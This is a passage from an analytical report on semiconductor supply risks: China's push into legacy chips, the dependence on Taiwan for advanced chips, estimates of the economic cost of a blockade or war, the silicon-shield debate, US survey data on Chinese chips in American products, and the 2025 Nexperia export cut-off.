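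Rühlig's support is not fully independent of Triolo's, because he uses the same 37 and 90 percent figures from an unpublished study and also relies on SMIC and its rival Hua Hong as examples. More recently, *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity, raised prices and made money at mature nodes in the first half of 2026, largely by selling to Chinese customers.

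### Chinese accounts and He Pengyu's essay

The usual Chinese explanation for the expansion is self-reliance. American controls have cut Chinese companies off from many advanced chips and machines, and manufacturers worry about which supplies they could lose next. The government has told state-owned companies to replace foreign technology suppliers by 2027. *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) identifies the wish for national control over critical process nodes as the main reason for the current building boom.

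A new American rule strengthened this argument in November 2026 by ending an exemption for foreign foundries. Previously, they could make a 16 nm or smaller chip for a Chinese designer without a licence if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Chinese designers of phone, car and optical communications chips now need a licence, an official ruling that their chip is not controlled, or a fab in China, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), a report by the Chinese business newspaper *Economic Observer* (经济观察报). China's commerce ministry accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures. The rule does not cover legacy chips, but it shows Chinese companies that they can suddenly lose access to foreign fabs, even for chips that foundries have mass-produced for more than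 ten years.

China's self-reliance in legacy chips and its displacement of foreign suppliers are largely the same change. When a Chinese carmaker replaces a German microcontroller with a Chinese one, the German company loses a sale whatever the motive. The motive matters more for predicting whether China would limit itself to supplying its own market.

In a January 2025 essay in the journal *Beijing Cultural Review*, He Pengyu, a postdoctoral researcher at Peking University's School of Government, argues that it should not. The title of the English translation, *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.*, is more triumphant than the original, which the Jamestown Foundation translates as "Why China Must Establish a Competitive Advantage in Traditional Chips".

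Much of the essay is about how companies learn by making older chips. They can improve a chip's design, materials and packaging without changing its process node, and the large market gives them many chances to do so. He Pengyu's model is Japan, whose companies made cheap chips for pocket calculators in the 1960s and 1970s while American chipmakers concentrated on chips for mainframe computers. Calculators had to use little power, so the Japanese companies developed CMOS, a type of circuit that most American manufacturers had neglected. They also became very good at mass-producing chips with few defects. They later used both advantages in memory chips, and by 1986 they dominated that market.

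He Pengyu argues that Japan's chip industry declined because it retreated. Under trade agreements with the United States, the Japanese government accepted a 20 percent foreign share of its chip market and limits on low prices. Japanese companies then concentrated on the most advanced technology and neglected new mass markets. He Pengyu concludes that China should not restrain its expansion and should make market dominance a strategic objective. He adds that since the United States has a "chokehold" on advanced chips, China could apply one to traditional chips in return.

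He Pengyu denies that China's expansion would create overcapacity. He notes that SMIC used more than 90 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2024, and that Hua Hong's reported rate was 105 percent. He argues that if the world has too many fabs, the surplus ones are older and less efficient. This answers the charge that China is building fabs it cannot fill, but it implies that less competitive producers would have to give way.

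On its face, the essay supports USTR's claims about displacement and the exploitation of dependence. It is much weaker evidence that the Chinese government has adopted those aims. He Pengyu is trying to change opinion, and he complains that people in China still dismiss legacy chips as backward and unprofitable. Unlike USTR, he attributes the recent growth to companies taking advantage of the shortage of 2020 and 2021. He would also have less reason to argue for a plan to dominate the market if the government had long been following one.

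The Jamestown Foundation acknowledges that He Pengyu is not prominent in chip policy, but it treats his essay as a statement of the reasoning behind Chinese strategy. It notes that his arguments spread quickly online and that other Chinese academics and policy specialists make similar ones, which shows that the idea of a legacy-chip chokehold has an audience in China. Inferring officials' intentions from the essay is riskier, because official strategy is seldom public and the inference is hard to check. The Big Fund's investments are better evidence of the government's priorities, and the export restrictions on gallium and germanium are better evidence that it will use other countries' dependence on China as leverage.

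### Objections and replies

Critics of the sceptical view can object that chips sold in China often leave the country inside other products. The head of one European chipmaker said that Chinese factories put about half of the chips it ships to China into products for Western buyers, according to CSIS's *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*, a 2024 article by Andreas Schumacher. SMIC's growing sales to Chinese customers may therefore include many chips that reach American and European homes inside appliances. Triolo accepts this, and notes that American companies import few separate legacy chips but many products that contain them. He would reply that these sales are still not dumping cheap chips on foreign markets. That is a fair answer to the claim about flooding, but it does not address the risk of dependence.

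Foreign chipmakers could suffer even if every Chinese chip stayed in China. If fabs there come to meet 90 percent of domestic demand instead of 37 percent, suppliers elsewhere will lose most of their share of the world's largest chip market. Ebrahimi expects them to sell the displaced chips in other countries, which would push prices down there. Triolo uses the 90 percent projection to rule out a Chinese surplus, but it also implies much of the displacement that worries USTR, though the figure includes foreign-owned fabs in China. Nor can the projection rule out a surplus of particular chips, because it combines markets that Triolo says analysts should keep separate.

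The sceptics' best objection is that Chinese plans often fail. China aimed to produce 70 percent of its own chips by 2025. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, a 2024 study of how the United States might restrict Chinese legacy chips, estimates that domestic companies supplied only about 12 percent in 2023, or 23 percent with foreign-owned fabs in China included. Semiconductors are the only one of the ten priority industries in Made in China 2025 to have missed the government's targets, according to Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24*.

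People who fear the expansion reply that the overall figure includes advanced chips, which China struggles to make, and that its share is much higher for some simple products. They also think waiting for proof of harm would be a mistake. In 2024 Rhodium found the data on fab use "inconclusive", but noted that American trade law allows action against a threat of future injury. Once a company has closed a fab and its staff have dispersed, a tariff will not quickly reopen the fab. The record of missed targets weakens USTR's premise that the state can direct the industry at will, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the state will keep trying.

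The two sides also read the companies' accounts differently. Triolo argues that the profit margins of SMIC and Hua Hong are close to the industry average, so subsidies do not explain their prices. But much of the support takes the form of share purchases by state funds that accept a lower return than private investors would. SIA cites OECD research that found China provided 86 percent of the below-market equity in the semiconductor companies studied between 2014 and 2018. Cheap equity allows a company to build more fabs, but the return that shareholders forgo does not appear in its accounts as a cost or a grant, so normal margins are poor evidence that subsidies have had little effect.

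High investment does not prove unfair subsidy either, because a young industry has to build its fabs before it can earn revenue from them, as Rhodium points out. *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* (Wang, 2026) reports that the foundry CanSemi is seeking money from the stock market despite persistent losses and negative gross margins, meaning that its sales do not cover the cost of production. These margins are hard to interpret because they could reflect prices that only a state-backed company can afford, or the cost of expensive new machines in a fab's early years.

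Triolo's point that foundries build to order has a similar limit. Foundries do not start a wafer without a customer, but they build the fab years earlier, and an empty production line gives them a strong reason to cut prices. Rhodium cites reports that SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip won customers from GlobalFoundries, Samsung and Taiwan's PSMC with low prices in late 2023, and that competitors responded by cutting their own prices by 10 to 30 percent. In KrASIA's *Global tech industry braces for "China shock" in mature chips*, an industry executive says that some foreign chipmakers that serve the Chinese market have also moved production to Chinese foundries because it costs less than using their own fabs.

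The solar comparison fits some chips better than others. Rühlig compared three types of chips by how easily buyers can switch suppliers and how well placed Chinese companies are to gain market share.

| Chip type | Ease of changing supplier | Position of Chinese companies | Risk for Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power MOSFETs (transistors that switch electric power) | Very high, because designs are fairly standard | Growing share and strong demand at home | High |
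| NAND flash memory | High | Fast growth from a small share, but export controls hinder progress | Limited, as Europe uses little and has no producer to lose |
| General-purpose microcontrollers | Low, because each runs software written for a particular use | Strong foreign competitors and strict qualification in cars | Low |

Power MOSFETs resemble solar panels in that they are standard products that buyers choose largely on price. The same may be true of silicon carbide wafers. The Jamestown Foundation reports that one Chinese company cut the price of a 6-inch wafer to $500 when the international price was $1,500, and it blames such competition for heavy losses at Wolfspeed, the leading American producer. Microcontrollers are much less like solar panels, because a buyer who switched suppliers would have to rewrite and retest software to save a small sum. Buyers would probably switch only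 under political pressure.

### The facts in dispute

Both sides could accept most of this evidence and still disagree, because they expect different things to happen in a crisis. Those who see a threat think China could stop foreign production lines by withholding cheap parts. Sceptics expect buyers to find substitutes, and note that China would lose customers and export income. Which side is right depends on how many Chinese chips foreign products contain and how quickly manufacturers can replace them. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, addressed the first question in its testimony to USTR, discussing whether Chinese chips made up enough of downstream products, by number and value, to create a risk of dependence. The Commerce Department's survey and the interruption of supplies from the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 provide some evidence on both questions.

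It is also uncertain how much US weapons depend on Chinese chips. The Jamestown Foundation cites a US Defense Department estimate that 99.5 percent of the department's capabilities rely on legacy chips. That estimate covers legacy chips regardless of where they were made, and American or Taiwanese fabs may well have made them. Showing that the military depends on China would require evidence about where the chips in particular weapons come from.

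Forecasts of a glut have changed with the market. *China's IC Market Flooding* (Hutcheson) described a period when fabs worldwide were using well below 80 percent of their mature-node capacity and a surplus in China had made prices collapse. By September 2026, buyers were competing for scarce mature-node chips, and some in the industry expected the shortage to last through 2028 (Liu, 2026, *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028*). The Taiwanese trade economist Roy Chun Lee nevertheless predicts that China will keep expanding its industrial overcapacity and exporting it (Chuang, 2026, *China's tech self-sufficiency drive keeps overcapacity in place*).

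Fabs built to relieve the shortage will still be there when demand falls, so the shortage has not ended the debate over China's expansion. Schumacher quotes a 2024 estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that China would need about four more years to meet its own demand for mature logic chips if it kept spending at the 2023 rate. By that estimate, any capacity added after about 2028 would need foreign customers or stand idle. Rhodium thinks the pressure to export would be greatest if China's economy slowed for a long time and foreign electronics manufacturers left the country.

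The longest-term disagreement is over whether success with legacy chips leads to success with advanced ones. He Pengyu's Japanese example implies that it can. The Congressional Research Service cites experts who believe that up to 80 percent of the technology carries over from one node to the next. Hsiao, however, notes that Chinese foundries' success at mature nodes has not closed the gap in lithography or in the most precise measuring equipment. If those machines are among the technology that does not carry over, even a large overlap may not be enough to produce advanced chips.

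## Opposing views of the concentration in Taiwan

Governments mostly fear that China will withhold legacy chips. Taiwan has no wish to withhold advanced chips, but governments fear that a war, a blockade or an earthquake will stop production there. Hardly anyone disputes that this would be very costly, but people disagree about whether the world's dependence on Taiwan also makes a war less likely. Many people in Taiwan think it does and call the chip industry a "silicon shield". In that view, moving production abroad may be dangerous, but people who see Taiwan as a single point of failure consider it the obvious remedy.

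### Taiwan as a single point of failure

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that 97 percent of high-end chips come from Taiwan. He called this "the single biggest threat to the world economy" and said that a blockade or the destruction of the fabs would be "an economic apocalypse" (quoted in Tung). The 97 percent figure is hard to reconcile with capacity data, unless "high-end" means only a few of the newest chips. A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report, republished by Insurance Journal (2026), puts Taiwan's share of cutting-edge logic capacity at 62 percent.

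Losing 62 percent would still halt production of many products, because a company that has designed a chip for TSMC's process cannot simply send the design to Samsung or Intel. The report estimates that Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales, and that smartphone sales worldwide could fall by as much as 80 percent once shops had sold their stock. Revenue from personal computers would fall less, by 30 to 40 percent, because Intel supplies more than 70 percent of their processors and could replace some of the lost supply.

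A blockade could stop the supply of chips without damaging any fabs. Bloomberg Economics suggests that China might begin by requiring ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan to pass a Chinese customs inspection, with its coast guard enforcing the order and its navy standing by. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, including the liquefied natural gas that its power stations rely on, which is difficult to store in large amounts. Fabs run day and night, and even a brief power cut can ruin the wafers inside the machines. Fabs also need photoresist from Japan and a steady supply of other chemicals, many of them too specialised to replace at short notice. Their lithography machines need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. A fab could run on its stocks for a while, but it would have to stop when the first essential item ran out.

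In a war, the fabs would probably stop sooner. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, so even precise missile strikes could hit fabs by accident. Cyberattacks could cut off their power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under bombardment.

Earthquakes are far more common than blockades, but recent ones have done much less harm than people feared. Shaking shuts down machines, spoils the wafers inside them and misaligns precise equipment. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours. A stronger earthquake nearer the main fabs could do lasting damage, though TSMC has spread its plants among several cities along the west coast.

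If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, other countries would need years to replace them. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. A company rebuilding a fab for an existing process could skip the development, but it would still need the building, the machines and people who know how to run them. In November 2026, TSMC filed for local tax breaks on a $22.6 billion site in Texas that would make chips at 2 nm or better. *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing budgets most of the $14 billion of equipment for 2030. Production would not start until 2031, about five years after the filing, even though TSMC is the company with the most experience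 and would be building in peacetime.

Customers would also find little spare capacity elsewhere. Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was already very large, and that a shortage of advanced packaging was limiting his customers' growth. He also said that customers cannot easily change foundries, because they have to learn the new process, make test chips and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity, which he estimates takes about five years in all. Wei has an interest in making his company sound irreplaceable, but the OECD's evidence on how specialised fabs are supports his general point.

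### Estimates of economic loss

Bloomberg Economics has produced the most detailed recent estimates. In its scenarios, a war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, and a blockade would cost about $5.9 trillion.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | World GDP | Taiwan | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | Lasts a year; no trade between the two; China stops exporting chips | −9.6% | −40% | −11% | −6.6% |
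| Blockade | Lasts a year; no chips leave Taiwan; 50% tariffs between the US and China | −5.3% | −12.5% | −8.9% | −3.2% |
| Higher tension | No major crisis; 25% tariffs between the US and China | −0.2% | Not given | −0.6% | −0.2% |

The researchers consider higher tension the most likely of these scenarios and give both the war and the full blockade a low probability for now. They assumed the 40 percent loss for Taiwan from the experience of other modern wars rather than calculating it.

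The blockade estimate depends mainly on how much production falls when chips run short. The researchers assume it falls in proportion, because a product missing one part cannot leave the factory. Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62 percent of its cutting-edge logic capacity and 31 percent of its capacity for less advanced chips, so they assume that output would fall by 60 percent for advanced electronics and by 30 percent for cars, home electronics and similar goods. Industries that use chips directly account for 5.3 percent of world output. Their own loss would be between 1.6 percent of world output (0.30 × 5.3) and 3.2 percent (0.60 × 5.3), depending on the mix of products. The rest of the estimated loss comes from suppliers that lose orders, from tariffs and from falling financial markets.

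In the war scenario, production outside China falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for other goods that contain chips. Fighting also closes ports across East Asia, so South Korea loses 23 percent of its GDP and Japan almost 15 percent.

Some of these assumptions probably make the totals too high. The researchers think a war might last only a few months and that a blockade would end well within a year. Companies could also draw on stocks of chips, although these would run out within weeks, according to the report. Other assumptions may make the totals too low. The model leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and magnets, and it may understate how far share prices would fall, given how much money is invested in AI. If the shortage halted all production that uses chips, a war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP.

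Avril Haines, then U.S. Director of National Intelligence, gave the Senate a much lower estimate in 2023. She said an invasion that stopped TSMC's production would cost the world between $600 billion and $1 trillion a year for the first few years. Her estimate covers the loss of TSMC's chips, while the war scenario also includes a collapse in trade and financial markets, which explains part of the difference. But even the blockade scenario, where chip shortages cause most of the damage, totals about six times her upper figure, so the two estimates must also differ on how much production depends on each chip. Haines called her figure a "general estimate" and did not explain the method. Bloomberg's number is therefore easier to examine, but it may not be more accurate.

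According to Tung, the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London estimated in June 2026 that a one-year conflict could cut world trade by up to half and cost Malaysia up to 41 percent of its GDP. These are upper limits, whereas Bloomberg's figures are central estimates for each scenario.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" around 2000 for the argument that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island. On this view, China would hesitate to attack because its own factories need Taiwanese chips, and the United States and other customers would come to Taiwan's aid because they need them too. President Lai Ching-te makes a milder version of the second claim in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's chips link global partners, strengthen supply chain* (2026), saying that the industry's connections abroad have strengthened Taiwan's international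 ties. He expects the world to rely on Taiwan even more as AI demand grows, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026).

The loss estimates support the claim that China would suffer badly, since it loses a larger share of its GDP than the United States does in both the war and blockade scenarios. Sceptics can accept these estimates and still doubt the shield, because they think Beijing would decide on political grounds and tolerate the losses.

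Much of Bloomberg Economics' analysis of Chinese politics supports the sceptics. Every Chinese leader since Mao Zedong has made unification with Taiwan a central goal, and Xi Jinping links it to the Communist Party's legitimacy. Xi also thinks the earlier policy of winning Taiwan over with economic incentives failed. Bloomberg Economics says the most likely trigger for an invasion is Chinese leaders coming to believe that Taiwan is about to separate permanently, in which case they might attack "despite the risks". It attributes their present caution mainly to an untested and corrupt military, a slowing economy, an unpredictable United States and the disaster that a failed invasion would be for the party. It treats chips only as one part of the economic cost.

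The long peace in the Taiwan Strait is also weak evidence for the shield, because China did not invade in the decades before TSMC was founded in 1987 either. The industry's growth did not prevent the crisis of 1996, when the United States sent an aircraft carrier through the strait.

American export controls may also have weakened the shield by reducing what China has to lose. Chinese companies cannot buy the best AI chips that TSMC makes. Since January 2025 American rules have also restricted their access to its 16 nm and newer processes, and the November 2026 rule tightened those limits. Changes in Bloomberg's estimates fit this argument. The 2024 edition, which appeared in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, put the cost of a war at $10 trillion and China's loss at 16.7 percent of its GDP. The new edition puts China's loss at 11 percent, while the American loss has barely changed.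 Some of the difference may come from changes to the model, so it is only weak evidence that China has become less dependent.

Beijing might also be able to pressure Taiwan without giving up the chips. Under a selective inspection regime, Chinese forces could stop weapons and some fuel while letting enough supplies in, and enough chips out, to keep the fabs working. The shield would offer less protection against this than against an invasion.

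Some people worry that China might invade Taiwan to capture the fabs. That seems a poor reason to start a war. Bloomberg Economics points out that the United States might extend its export controls to a Taiwan under Chinese rule, and the fabs could not maintain their output for long without American, Dutch and Japanese parts and servicing.

#### Whether allies would act for chips

American officials often cite chips when they explain why Taiwan matters, but they have other reasons to care about it. Taiwan is part of the chain of islands that limits the reach of China's navy, and allies such as Japan would see a failure to help Taiwan as a sign that they could not rely on the United States either. The United States sent aircraft carriers to the waters near Taiwan in 1996, when TSMC was still a fairly small company. American support therefore does not prove that Taiwan owes its security to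 chips.

President Donald Trump has questioned why the United States should defend Taiwan and said during the 2024 campaign that Taiwan should "pay insurance". In office, he has returned to the traditional policy of not saying whether the United States would fight. Strategic Analysis Australia's *What a Taiwan war would mean* reports that the US defence secretary has described the aim in Asia as a "genuinely stable equilibrium" in which China cannot dominate the region, and argues that large economic interests lie behind this policy.

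Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that the shield could become a trap for the United States. Even if the United States cared only about chips, it would have reason to hesitate before intervening, because fighting for the fabs could easily destroy them. Bloomberg Economics expects American intervention to make a war longer, larger and more intense. The case for intervention is better in a blockade, since the fabs might still be intact and breaking the blockade would let them export again. Chips therefore give the United States a strong reason to prevent a war over Taiwan, but a weaker reason to join one after it starts.

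In *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, Fan (2026) reports that David Feith, a former official of the US National Security Council, called Taiwan's role in AI supply irreplaceable for the foreseeable future but said it would be worrying if Taiwan invested too little in asymmetric defence. Such a defence uses relatively cheap weapons, such as mines and mobile missiles, that help a smaller force resist a larger one. The opposition, which controls Taiwan's legislature, has resisted larger defence budgets. If believing that the chip industry protects Taiwan makes voters less willing to pay for weapons, that belief could leave the island less safe.

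### The dispute over moving production

The US government wants much more of the industry to be in the United States. Focus Taiwan reports that Trump has said the country will have half of the world's chipmaking capacity by 2028, which experts call impossible. Their judgement is credible, since the country had only about a tenth of world capacity in 2022.

TSMC has nevertheless expanded its American plans several times. According to NIST, a January 2026 trade agreement calls for Taiwanese companies to invest $250 billion in the United States, and for another $250 billion of Taiwanese investment to bring over the rest of the supply chain. On 1 July, Trump said that TSMC would double its Arizona site, though the company had not confirmed this. Two weeks later, TSMC added $100 billion to its earlier commitment of $165 billion, for a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants. It gave no firm schedule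 and said that the pace would depend on demand.

The announcement added to fears in Taiwan that the island would lose its lead. The Cabinet replied that it respected TSMC's expansion abroad but would work to keep the company's most advanced technology and most of its capacity at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The Cabinet is helping TSMC find land, water and electricity for new fabs. Washinmura's *TSMC Hints at Further US Investment* (2026) reports that Wei said TSMC would have to discuss any new American investment with the government and get its approval before announcing it.

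Taiwanese officials describe their technology policy as "N-2", meaning that a company may use a process abroad only if it is at least two generations behind the newest one at home. How strict the policy is depends on which process officials count as the newest. TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips at its second Arizona fab from the third quarter of 2027. By then it will have been mass-producing 2 nm chips in Taiwan for more than a year and preparing its next process, A14, for volume production in 2028. Arizona will be two generations behind if officials count from A14, but only one if they count from the newest process in mass production. The proposed Texas site should comply either way, because 2 nm will be an old process for TSMC by 2031.

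TSMC still plans to build about 70 percent of its new advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. In its October 2026 earnings call, the company said it would build 13 there over the next several years and five or six abroad. It also said it was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, but insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such fab. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, does not expect American capacity to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

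People who believe in the silicon shield worry that the United States will care less about Taiwan's fate once it has its own advanced fabs. But the shield also depends on what China would lose by attacking, and fabs in Arizona do little to reduce that loss, because China could hardly expect to buy American-made chips during a war with the United States.

Relocating chip production to the United States could even make American help more likely. As long as the United States depends on Taiwan for its most important chips, China can threaten that supply to discourage it from intervening in a crisis. Having its own fabs would help the United States resist this pressure. The effect on Taiwan's safety therefore depends on why the United States would fight. Moving production weakens Taiwan's protection if the United States would fight mainly for chips, but removes a reason not to intervene if it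 would fight for its allies and its position in Asia.

Neither effect is likely to be large before the 2030s, because Taiwan will still make most of the world's advanced chips until then. The United States will remain exposed to a war there for years, however important it comes to consider the island.

### Taiwan's legacy chips

Taiwan is one of the largest suppliers of legacy chips, although discussion of a war over the island usually centres on advanced chips. UMC and PSMC, two of its foundries, make chips mainly for cars, industrial equipment and consumer goods. Taiwan meets about 18 percent of carmakers' demand for chips worldwide, and Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing this supply in 2026 would put up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen vehicles at risk.

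Taiwan matters even more to buyers who want to avoid China. By Bloomberg's figures, Taiwan has 31 percent of the world's capacity for less advanced chips and China has 32 percent, so Taiwan has about 46 percent of the capacity outside China (31 ÷ 68). Among foundries, that share was about 64 percent in 2024 by TrendForce's figures. When the count also includes all the fabs that chipmakers run for themselves, the share was at most 42 percent in 2023 by the Semiconductor Industry Association's figures.

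In Bloomberg's war scenario, Taiwan's fabs stop and China halts its chip exports, leaving the rest of the world with about 37 percent of the capacity for less advanced chips. Companies that rely on foundries would be worse off, because foundries outside China and Taiwan had only 24 percent of mature-node foundry capacity in 2024. TrendForce's projections imply that this share will fall to 21 percent by 2030, even as governments spend heavily to make supply more secure. Bloomberg's analysts note that legacy chips are easier to replace than the newest ones, but this is less reassuring if the two largest suppliers are lost at the same time.

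Policies that treat dependence on China and dependence on Taiwan separately can therefore move the risk without reducing it. If a tariff persuades an American manufacturer to switch from a Chinese foundry to UMC's fabs in Taiwan, the company is safer from a Chinese export ban but no safer in a war. A fab in a third country helps with both risks. TSMC says it is adding mature-node capacity in Japan for image sensors and in Germany for cars and industrial equipment, although these plants are small compared with Taiwan's existing capacity.

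China could stop exporting legacy chips in a trade dispute without any fighting near Taiwan. Taiwanese fabs would then keep running, and many foreign manufacturers would look to them first for substitutes.

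## What a cut-off of Chinese legacy chips would do

If China stopped exporting legacy chips, manufacturers in other countries would first have to find out which of their products contain them, and many could not. The US government surveyed American companies in 2024 and concluded that most of their products contained Chinese chips, but usually very few. The closest China has come to a cut-off was in October 2025, when it blocked exports from the main packaging plant of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. Within weeks, carmakers were losing production because they lacked parts that cost about two cents each.

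### How widely American products use Chinese chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, sent out its survey in January 2024 and published the results that December. It received answers from 97 companies that put chips into their products, in industries including cars, medical devices and aerospace. Together they had nearly $3 trillion in annual revenue and used about $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of world chip sales in 2023. The bureau also asked 22 chip suppliers about their use of Chinese foundries.

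The survey's main figures cover only chips that Chinese-owned foundries made in China. Of the 97 companies, 38 percent said their products contained some of these chips, 17 percent said they contained none, and 44 percent could not tell. Companies often buy finished electronics or order through distributors, and their suppliers may treat detailed parts lists as confidential. The bureau still estimated that products accounting for 66 percent of the companies' sales contained, or probably contained, at least one such chip. Adding chips from foreign-owned fabs in China, such as TSMC's and Samsung's, raises the figure to 84 percent.

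Chinese-owned foundries made only 2.8 percent of the chips in these products by number and 1.3 percent by value, so the average price of their chips was a little under half the overall average. This is mainly because Chinese foundries specialise in cheaper types.

Such a small share of chips can end up in so many products because most products contain many chips. If 2.8 percent of chips are Chinese and manufacturers pick chips at random, a product with *n* chips has a probability of 1 − 0.972ⁿ of containing at least one Chinese chip. The probability is 25 percent for a product with 10 chips and 68 percent for one with 40. A car with 1,700 chips would contain about 48 Chinese ones on average, and would almost certainly have at least one.

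Chinese chips are unevenly spread across companies. Three large companies accounted for over half of the mature-node chips that respondents identified and for 80 percent of the Chinese ones. If the three used half of all the chips, 4.5 percent of theirs would be Chinese (0.8 × 2.8 ÷ 0.5), compared with 1.1 percent of everyone else's. At 1.1 percent, a product with 40 chips has only a 36 percent chance of containing a Chinese one, and it would need about 100 chips to reach 68 percent. The 2.8 percent average therefore depends on the three companies, but the conclusion that most complex products contain Chinese chips holds without them.

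The companies were also unsure of their answers. They had full or fairly high confidence in what they knew about the chips in just under a third of their products. Those with full confidence put the Chinese share at 1.6 percent by value, those with fairly high confidence at 0.7 percent, and the less confident at 1.1 percent. This rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but companies that know little about their suppliers could all be making the same mistake. The figures describe American companies in early 2024, and Chinese foundries have added a lot of capacity since.

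The survey classified chips by where the wafer was made, which is its most important limitation for judging a cut-off. If a German fab made a wafer and a Chinese plant packaged it, the bureau would not count the chips as Chinese, but China could still block their export.

#### How many of these chips suppliers could move

Almost all the Chinese-made chips in the survey came from American or European designers, which choose the foundry and can, in principle, choose another. Three quarters of American companies' chips come from suppliers that do not use Chinese-owned foundries, and the remaining suppliers use such foundries for only 6 percent of their production.

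Cost was the main reason for using these foundries. Where suppliers could compare prices, 72 percent of wafers were cheaper at the Chinese foundry, and the median price was 10 percent lower. Suppliers already had other foundries making 41 percent of the chips they bought from Chinese ones. For 31 percent, they said no other foundry was available. For the remaining 28 percent, an alternative apparently existed but suppliers were not using it.

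After a ban, the other foundries could increase production of the 41 percent fairly quickly if they had spare capacity. Suppliers would have to adapt the designs of the 28 percent to a new foundry's process, and customers would have to qualify the adapted chips. The remaining 31 percent would be hardest to replace. A much higher price might persuade some foundries to make them, but those foundries would still need time to prepare. Since Chinese-owned foundries make less than 2 percent of the suppliers' chips by sales, this 31 percent accounts for roughly 0.6 percent of sales at most.

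Few suppliers seemed to be planning a large move into China. Although 77 percent expected to use foundries more by 2032, only 32 percent expected to use Chinese ones more.

### Why a cheap part can stop an assembly line

The 1.3 percent share by value is a poor guide to the damage a ban could do, because one missing chip can hold up a whole car. A carmaker with enough of every other part for 1,000 cars but only 600 brake chips can finish only 600 cars, whatever the chips cost. The Chinese chips in the Commerce survey were worth about $1.4 billion (1.3 percent of $111 billion), but the products that contain them may bring in close to $2 trillion a year (66 percent of nearly $3 trillion). A ban would put only part of those sales at risk, depending on how many chips companies had in stock and how soon they found substitutes.

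The chip shortage of 2021 led carmakers to build millions fewer vehicles than planned, even without an export ban. Carmakers had cut their chip orders when sales collapsed in spring 2020, and foundries gave the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics, which people stuck at home were buying in large numbers. Demand for cars then recovered faster than carmakers expected, but the fabs were full. A fire at a Japanese chip plant in 2021 worsened the shortage. Carmakers would have paid several times the usual price for a missing microcontroller, but paying more could not get one made quickly.

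Hazarika (2025) of S&P Global Mobility, an automotive research firm, points out that that shortage affected microcontrollers, analogue chips and foundry capacity at many suppliers at once. Carmakers therefore had few alternative suppliers.

Afterwards, the industry promised to hold more stock and find second suppliers. Toyota had already told its suppliers to keep several months' worth of chips, a policy it adopted after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Other companies had no backup for some parts, especially the simplest ones. According to a Reuters investigation published by The Jerusalem Post, one European carmaker did not normally arrange alternatives to Nexperia's chips because the Nexperia chips were so cheap and easy to get.

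### The Nexperia cut-off

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, and ships more than 110 billion products a year (Nexperia, *Update on company developments*, 2025). Its 2025 revenue was $2.04 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026), so the average product sells for just under two cents. A car often contains hundreds of these products. Nexperia has only about 5 percent of the world market for silicon discrete chips in cars by value, but a much larger share by number of chips.

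Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packaged about 70 percent of its products. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2018. The United States put Wingtech on an export blacklist in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the blacklist to subsidiaries in which blacklisted companies own more than half, which included Nexperia.

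The next day, the Dutch government invoked the rarely used Goods Availability Act, which let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. According to *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (Chin, 2025), Dutch intelligence services suspected that the company was moving sensitive operations out of Europe despite earlier assurances. A week later, an Amsterdam court separately suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator.

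China responded on 4 October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese plants and subcontractors to export certain finished products without a licence. The Chinese plants also stopped following instructions from the Dutch headquarters. Li Xing, a Chinese professor of international relations, told Reuters that the Dutch had taken over only an office building.

A second stoppage began on 26 October, when the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit refused to pay for them. On 1 November, soon after the American and Chinese presidents agreed a trade truce, China said it would exempt eligible exports from its ban, according to TrendForce (2025). The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. The export ban was fully in force for about four weeks, but the headquarters had not resumed normal wafer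 supplies to Dongguan more than a year later.

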